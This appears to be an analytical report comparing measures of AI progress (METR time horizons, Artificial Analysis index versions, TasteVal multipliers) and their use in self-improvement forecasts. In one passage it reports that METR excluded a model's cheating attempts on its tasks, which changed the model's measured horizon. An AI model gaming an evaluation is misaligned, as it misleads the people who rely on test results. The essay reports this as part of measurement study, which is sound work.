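The obvious response is to add harder tasks, but this can change the results of models that were far below the ceiling. In January, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

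The longer tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed.

| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
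| Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Opus 4.5's time horizon is 34 times GPT-4's on the old task suite and 89 times on the new one. Neither model had changed, but the second ratio contains about 1.4 more doublings, so METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for selecting them.

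METR replaced its testing software at the same time. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, so the software doesn't explain its rise to 320. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but on the new tasks their horizons were almost the same with either one. METR concluded that most of the change in its estimates came from the tasks and random noise.

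Only 14 of the 33 models in the old series have a horizon on the new suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed a substantially different scaffold. For the long-term trend, METR joined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new series without adjusting them. Given how far GPT-4's estimate fell, the estimates for these older models might well have changed too, so the combined trend could have a hidden jump where the two series meet.

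A correction to the analysis is easier to apply to a whole series. METR's fitting program had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. METR could refit its existing results without access to the old models.

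METR's progress report for February 2026 already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a further update from METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of the open-ended tasks, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If the task is scored only on usefulness, every model gets the lowest score, so the task can't yet show which model came closest.

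### An index rebuilt in stages

Replacing tasks is even more common in indexes that combine many benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index several times in 2026. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how version 4.0 of the index moved from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tasks. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced harder task sets to separate the best models more clearly. On 4 September, it removed GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, because it was saturated. Version 4.3 of the index then replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with Terminal-Bench 4.0.

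Version 5 followed in the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, grouped into four equally weighted categories. Four of these evaluations, with 35% of the total weight, were added in versions 4.2 and 4.3, which the company described as early instalments of version 5.

Scores from different versions can't be compared directly. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51 points, and Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with 63. The 12-point difference reflects changes in the tests and graders as well as improvement in the models. Artificial Analysis says better grading in version 4.1.1 slightly raised scores, while harder tasks would have lowered them, so the real improvement could be larger or smaller than 12 points.

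Sebastian Raschka (2026), who records index scores in an online gallery of AI models, keeps the totals from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields. If a model has no version 5.0 score, he enters "N/A" even if it has an older one. This breaks the trend line but avoids showing a false trend across versions. Models with both scores could later be used to link the versions.

Some parts of the index use Elo ratings, which come from comparing submissions in pairs. Elo ratings have no maximum, because a better model can always beat the current leader, as long as the graders can tell which submission is better. But the index itself needs a bounded score. For AA-Briefcase, the business test with the most weight in the index, Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving GPT-5.5 at medium effort a rating of 1,000. It then converts each rating R to

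(R − 500) / 2,000

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Any model rated above 2,500 would therefore get full marks. The company may adjust the conversion as models improve, but this would again make old and new totals harder to compare.

### Leaving room above the experts

A series lasts longer if its tasks have room for improvement from the start. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn accept only tasks with a continuous score, such as prediction error, whose best possible value is far beyond expert performance. On most tasks, the only limit is theoretical, such as error that no model could remove. To avoid a floor, they also require that an expert can far exceed the naive baseline within 40 GPU hours.

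The tasks still seem to leave room for scores above the experts' results. In the forced-thinking scaffold, Opus 5.0 reached a performance multiplier of 1.29, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.61, apparently on six of the eight tasks. Opus 5.5 reached 1.14 in the standard setup.

A continuous score can still flatten as it approaches its limit. If the lowest possible prediction error is 3.5 and each generation halves the distance to it, the error might fall from 4.5 to 4.0, then to 3.75 and 3.625 (invented numbers), with each gain half the size of the last. A tester can tell the models apart only while the gains are larger than the random variation between runs.

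### Keeping some of the old tasks

When a tester does have to replace tasks, some of the old ones can stay in the new version as anchors. Suppose a model scores 73% on the anchors and 50% on the new tasks. On the logistic scale, the new tasks are one step harder. A later model that scores 88% on the new tasks is two steps above their difficulty and three steps above that of the anchors, so it would score about 95% on the anchors. The new tasks measure its progress much more clearly, and the anchors keep the results on the original scale.

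When METR changed its task suite, 102 of the original 170 tasks stayed the same, so many tasks could serve as anchors. But anchors also saturate eventually, and the longer a tester keeps them, the more likely they are to leak. The calculation also assumes that the old and new tasks test the same ability. If the old tasks test coding and the new ones test research judgment, the new tasks might be harder for one model and easier for another, and no single adjustment would be right for both.

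### *TasteVal*'s chain of references

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks the same but use three references, because no single reference gives informative compute multipliers for both very weak and very strong models. The references are GPT-4, the human experts, and Opus 5.0 at maximum effort.

The reference curves for GPT-4, Opus 5.0 and the experts each combine the best points from all their runs on a task. Each model is compared with the reference closest to it in release date. For this comparison, the experts are assigned the release date of Opus 4.8.

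To put all the results on the expert scale, Jaffe and Sherburn need to know how much more efficient each reference is than the one before it. They estimate this from bridge models, which can be measured against both references. A model qualifies as a bridge if its overall multiplier against each reference is between 0.05 and 3.0. Below 0.05, the reference would have matched the model's final result in less than two of its 40 GPU hours, possibly with its first submission. Above 3.0, the model would have passed the reference's best score within about 13 hours, so most of the model's run wouldn't count.

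For each bridge model,

ratio = multiplier against the older reference / multiplier against the newer reference

Suppose that two models can link the experts to Opus 5.0 on one task (the numbers are invented).

| Bridge model | Against the experts | Against Opus 5.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.45 | 2.67 |

The geometric mean of the two ratios is √(1.50 × 2.67) = 2.0, so Opus 5.0 counts as twice as efficient as the experts on this task. If a newer model is 1.4 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, its multiplier on the expert scale is 1.4 × 2.0 = 2.8x.

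For old models, the conversion goes the other way. If a bridge model scores 2.0 against GPT-4 and 0.1 against the experts, the experts are 20 times as efficient as GPT-4. Another old model that is 1.5 times as efficient as GPT-4 then scores 1.5/20, or 0.075, against the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn do these conversions separately for each task, then average the results.

The method assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score. In the example, the ratio is 1.50 at model A's final score and 2.67 at model B's. The difference could be noise, or Opus 5.0's advantage over the experts could grow as the task gets harder. In the second case, an average of 2.0 would be too low for a very strong model. The measured ratio also varies up to ninefold across tasks, so one conversion factor for the whole benchmark would be inaccurate.

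The fast recent growth is probably not an artifact of the chain, since comparing every model directly with the experts gave much the same doubling time. The choice of bridge models also made little difference. Widening their range to 0.02–5.0 raised the median doubling time from 2.7 to 3.0 months.

The individual multipliers are less certain than their intervals suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the references' curves and the choice of bridge models fixed when calculating the intervals, so the intervals don't account for luck in the reference runs, such as an expert having an unusually good week.

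Adding a new reference to the chain can extend the scale without changing any old scores. Jaffe and Sherburn rejected item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together, partly because its standard form revises every model's score when new results arrive. But each new reference adds another conversion with its own error. Four conversions with independent errors of about 20% each would have a combined uncertainty of about 40%. A new reference also can't make the tasks harder. If two models both reach the lowest possible error with their first submission, no choice of reference will show which one is better.

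## Do gains in judgment lag, match or exceed gains in execution?

The answer depends on the units. METR measures execution in hours of skilled human work, Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental judgment in multiples of computing time, and many tests of either ability give a percentage. Nobody knows how many hours of task length are equivalent to one doubling of compute efficiency.

Doubling times also depend on the choice of scale, even though they are all in months. If a quantity doubles every three months, its square root doubles every six, and either could be the better measure of an ability. *TasteVal*'s two scores for judgment have recent doubling times of 3.0 months for the compute multiplier and 14.6 months for the performance multiplier. The length of the software tasks that models can complete, a measure of execution, doubles about every four months. Judgment is therefore improving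 either faster than execution or less than a third as fast, depending on the multiplier.

Three comparisons partly avoid this problem. A researcher can check whether the same models lead in both judgment and execution, measure both against the same experts, or work out how much judgment improves for each point of general capability.

### How fast execution has improved

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that its time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would add only a few days to the doubling time. Later estimates are closer to four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated 4.2 months, though for tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of half the time. Anthropic also puts the doubling time at roughly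 four months, down from seven in earlier years.

Changing one value in Anthropic's examples can change the trend. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 could complete 90-minute tasks a year later, and Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks a year after that. On these figures, task length doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every 4.0 months in the second, so growth slowed. But METR's January table lists Sonnet 3.7 at only 60 minutes, which makes the doubling times nearly equal, at 3.1 and 3.3 months.

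Anthropic also runs its own test on every new model. The model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup therefore doubled 4.1 times in 11 months, or once every 2.7 months. But this estimate comes from two models and one program, and a single good trick might at least double the speedup.

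METR has also begun to compare agents with experts by how much they spend. Its *Expenditure horizon* (Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to NanoGPT, and Jaffe and Sherburn cite it as evidence that agents are approaching experts' cost-effectiveness on optimisation tasks close to frontier research. The expenditure horizon is apparently the budget above which experts get better results than agents for the same money. Jaffe and Sherburn couldn't find such a budget for Opus 5.5 on the four *TasteVal* tasks they plotted, because the model did better than the experts at lower cost throughout.

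The usual measure of general capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate was 14 points a year. The index has no natural zero, so it has no meaningful doubling time.

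All of these measures of execution also partly measure judgment. For example, an agent that speeds up a program has to decide which change to try next, so some of the measured gains in execution may be gains in judgment.

### Do the same models lead?

The table compares METR's time horizons with *TasteVal*'s compute multipliers for six models. (METR tested a slightly later version of GPT-4.)

| Model | Time horizon | Compute multiplier |
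|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6 minutes | 0.03 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 0.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | 0.59 |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 0.40 |

The two measures rank the models in nearly the same order. This doesn't show which ability grew faster, because any two abilities that improve over time tend to rank models by age.

The table can still show whether the relationship between the two measures has changed, and the choice of units matters much less for this. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 6.5 times and the compute multiplier doubled twice, or about 0.3 doublings of the multiplier per doubling of the horizon. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 1.2 times and the multiplier 1.7 times, a ratio of about 1.5. If METR's correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.5 by the full 20%, the ratio would be 1.2.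 Either way, judgment gained much more relative to execution in this step than before.

A single step between two models is weak evidence, as the step from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol shows. If Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, the multiplier doubled 2.1 times for each doubling of the horizon. When METR left out Sol's cheating attempts, Sol's horizon was 71 hours, which reduces the figure to 0.6. That is still twice the earlier rate, but it means the multiplier doubled fewer times than the horizon instead of more.

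Rankings can also show whether judgment and execution are separate abilities. In the 36 long tasks that Li and colleagues gave to seven models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro found strong solutions equally quickly, both scoring 0.555. But GPT-5.5 was better at turning its changes into working results, scoring 0.958 against Gemini's 0.889, while Gemini was better at keeping its best result and recovering from setbacks. Models can therefore rank differently on the two abilities, although Opus 4.7 scored highest on both solution-finding and execution.

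### Distance from the experts

Models passed a human standard in execution before they passed one in judgment. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make its training program 4 times as fast. Opus 4 fell short of that speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview far exceeded it by April 2026. On *TasteVal*, Opus 5.0 became the first model in the standard setup to score above the best experts in July 2026, and Opus 5.5 became the first to do so by more than the margin of error in September.

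The delay of three months or more may only reflect a difference in standards. For the training program, the standard is what one skilled person achieves in a working day, while for *TasteVal* it is the best specialist attempt, which is harder to match. A fair comparison would have the same experts do both kinds of work under the same limits.

In one Anthropic project, people and Claude agents each handled both judgment and execution in studying whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing.

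The agents designed all their own experiments, so this is a strong result for experimental judgment as well as coding. But 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a normal week, so the agents may have won partly by trying more things. Anthropic also found that the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Judgment gained per point of general capability

The best evidence that judgment is growing faster than other abilities comes from comparing it with the ECI. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted compute multipliers against ECI scores instead of release dates, the trend again broke at GPT-5.2 (p = 0.003). The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and has doubled every 4.6 points since (interval 3.1 to 8.8).

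GPT-5.2 has an ECI score of 153.5, and Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra 167. At the old rate, those 13.5 points would have raised the compute multiplier from GPT-5.2's 0.28 to about 0.51, but Astra's multiplier is 1.60.

Combining the two sets of trends gives a rough idea of how much of the acceleration came from faster growth in general capability:

ECI points per year = 12 × (points per doubling) / (months per doubling)

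This gives 13.5 points a year before the break (12 × 15.7/14.0) and 18.4 after it (12 × 4.6/3.0). The tested models' general capability therefore grew about 1.4 times as fast after the break, and the judgment gained per point was 3.4 times as large. Together these two factors account for the 4.7-fold increase in judgment's growth rate, with most of it coming from the second. The split is approximate because 18.4 is above Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 to 15 points a year, at which 4.6 points would take nearly four months instead of three.

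The main weakness of this evidence is that the ECI measures general capability, so judgment can improve faster than the index without improving faster than execution. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days to four months and the ECI rises 14.5 points a year, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of 3.5 to 4.8 points. The recent figure for the compute multiplier, 4.6 points per doubling, is in the same range, so execution may have grown just as fast as judgment relative to the index.

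The index may also miss abilities that matter for AI research. On OpenAI's version of the index, thezvi found a very small gap between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two models differed substantially on several other tests.

### The case that they are growing equally fast

The recent doubling times for execution range from 2.7 to about four months, all within the interval for the compute multiplier's doubling time, 1.7 to 5.0 months. Judgment and execution could therefore be growing at the same rate, but judgment could also be doubling every 1.7 months while execution takes about four, or every 5.0 months while execution takes 2.7.

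A better argument for equal growth is that the tests may be measuring much the same skill. *TasteVal*, Anthropic's training program and the NanoGPT speedrun all require the model to improve a given score. Jaffe and Sherburn describe progress on their tasks as shallow and moderate optimisation, an idea they take from Manish Shetty's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (2026), published by METR. If the same skill drives progress on all these tests, similar growth is unsurprising and is weak evidence about judgment on problems without a score. The *TasteVal* runs with a hidden score gave no sign of slower growth, but they covered only two models.

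### Where judgment lags

The performance multiplier is the weakest evidence of a lag, even though its doubling time of 14.6 months is by far the longest. Execution can look just as slow when measured on a similar scale. In those 11 months, Anthropic's models went from making a program run 3 times as fast to making it run 52 times as fast, which raised the share of the original running time saved from 67% to 98%. That is a relative increase of only 47%, or a doubling time of about 20 months.

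Two of Anthropic's percentages are more useful to compare, because both come from its own models and its researchers' or engineers' real work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The best model's win rate in the test of next research steps rose from 51% to 64% between November 2025 and April 2026. On the logistic scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the coding success rate rose by 2.2 and the win rate by 0.5, so the coding success rate rose more than three times as fast per month.

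This suggests a real lag, but the coding tasks changed over time, and solving an open-ended problem also takes judgment. The comparison is also between a success rate and a win rate against a person. The next-step test has a practical ceiling, which Anthropic estimates from the answers of a model that could see the whole session. If that ceiling is well below 100%, the logistic scale understates the gain in judgment.

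The agents that Li and colleagues tested scored much higher for execution than for finding strong solutions, but this gap is weak evidence that their judgment lags. An agent earns a high execution score by producing valid results, however modest, while the other score depends on how quickly it gets close to an expert's solution. Even an agent with excellent judgment would lose points while its first experiments were running. The differences between types of task are more informative. In model development, the agents had their highest execution score, 0.985, but their lowest score for keeping good results and recovering from bad ones, 0.743. They could run almost anything they proposed but often failed to keep an improvement. Of the 252 best solutions (one for each model on each task), only three counted as new approaches.

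Judgment lags execution most clearly in problem selection. Among the political science proposals, the newest models' study designs usually beat the published ones, but hardly any model's questions did. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly concluded from its own work that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. Poor measurement could explain part of this difference. A faster program is easy to recognise, whereas human graders couldn't agree on which political science questions were better.

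On current evidence, experimental judgment lagged behind execution until late 2025 and has probably kept up with it since, at least on problems with a clear score. Problem selection has improved much less.

### Automation inside the laboratories

AI laboratories report rapid growth in how much work models do. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Both figures mostly measure execution rather than judgment, and Anthropic thinks they overstate the true gain.

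Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring judgment. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), the company estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading a piece of work presumably includes deciding what to do next, so the rise is some evidence of better judgment.

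But this series doesn't track a fixed set of tasks. Staff may hand over more work because they trust the model more, or because the software around it has improved, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The mix of work also changes. If a laboratory with 100 projects led by people and one led by Claude added 34 small projects that Claude could lead and that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share of projects would rise from 1% to 26% without any improvement in the model. Anthropic reports that staff use Claude for work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, such as clearing up long-neglected code.

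In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. This definition doesn't include problem selection. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. A flat success rate could hide an improvement if researchers gave newer models harder tasks, but it doesn't support a claim of rapid progress.

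METR found that four leading laboratories didn't appear to rely on agents to set research agendas. This is consistent with agents' problem selection lagging behind their execution, but a laboratory might keep those decisions for its staff even if a model could make them well.

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It classified Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, its first such rating for an externally released model. Sol, which launched the same day according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), fell below that level.

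The determination drew on five tests, which thezvi describes by quoting the card. In one, the model reads the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and identifies the cause, which tests its ability to interpret results. In the other four, it writes a fast program for an OpenAI chip, shortens the training of a small language model, improves an already trained model within a fixed budget, or builds a model for a data competition. These four test execution along with some experimental judgment. In all five, OpenAI has already chosen the problem. The newsletter's author thinks the tests are good enough to judge the model's level only when combined with experience from internal use. A single threshold also can't show how fast judgment is improving.

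### What the rate does to forecasts

A lag in problem selection may not matter much if problem selection is a small part of the work. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, and that research would accelerate even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people could spend their time setting directions for far more work. If people still have to do a share f of the labour and the rest takes no time, the labour goes at most 1/f times as fast, or 20 times when f is 5%. But faster labour doesn't make computing time less scarce, so forecasts of automated AI research remain sensitive to how fast judgment improves.

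Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into two existing models to see what would change. They describe the results as naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Both calculations assume that judgment improves as much per ECI point in frontier research, with its large clusters and unclear goals, as it does on *TasteVal*.

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI progress might speed up once AI has fully automated coding. One possible outcome is a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgment alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. Jaffe and Sherburn took the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters, under which research taste doubles about every 8 ECI points, and changed that figure to 4.6.

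| Result over 10,000 simulations | About 8 points per doubling | 4.6 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

The change is large, but the 95% interval for the new figure runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, so Kokotajlo's original figure of 8 is still compatible with the *TasteVal* data.

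The calculation also assumes that the recent rate continues throughout the forecast. At 14 to 15 ECI points a year, the index would rise by about 31 points between the release of Opus 5.5 and late 2028, and a multiplier of 2.3 would grow to roughly 250. Such a model would need about ten minutes of chip time to match the best expert's 40 hours. Scoring a submission can take almost that long, so the trend could continue that far only on larger and harder problems than the present tasks.

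The assumption most at odds with the other evidence is that the unmeasured parts of research taste, such as problem selection, improve as fast as experimental judgment. Suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental judgment and problem selection, and problem selection doesn't improve. Experimental judgment would then have to quadruple for overall taste to double, which takes 9.2 points at the recent rate. That is slower than Kokotajlo's original assumption, so the forecast would move later instead of earlier. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how much the forecast depends on problem selection, which nobody has measured well.

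The second calculation uses *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which asks when AI could make algorithmic progress self-sustaining. In its model, each extra ECI point must raise total research effort by more than 0.154 on a natural-log scale, or about 17%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated the actual effect at about 0.09, which is too little, but they left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second contribution, because better experiments get more out of the same computing time:

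ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151 per ECI point

This figure is very close to the threshold, but the interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling corresponds to a range of 0.08 to 0.22, which extends well to either side. The rate before December 2025 gives only 0.04. The contribution also has to be scaled by the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress would sustain itself in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, if the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues put this return between 0.15 and 0.3, so the condition holds for most of their range. The result also requires that their original estimate didn't already include some experimental judgment; otherwise the calculation would count the same gain twice.

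The result is much weaker if people remain involved. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and it isn't self-sustaining at all once experiments account for more than about 30% of spending.
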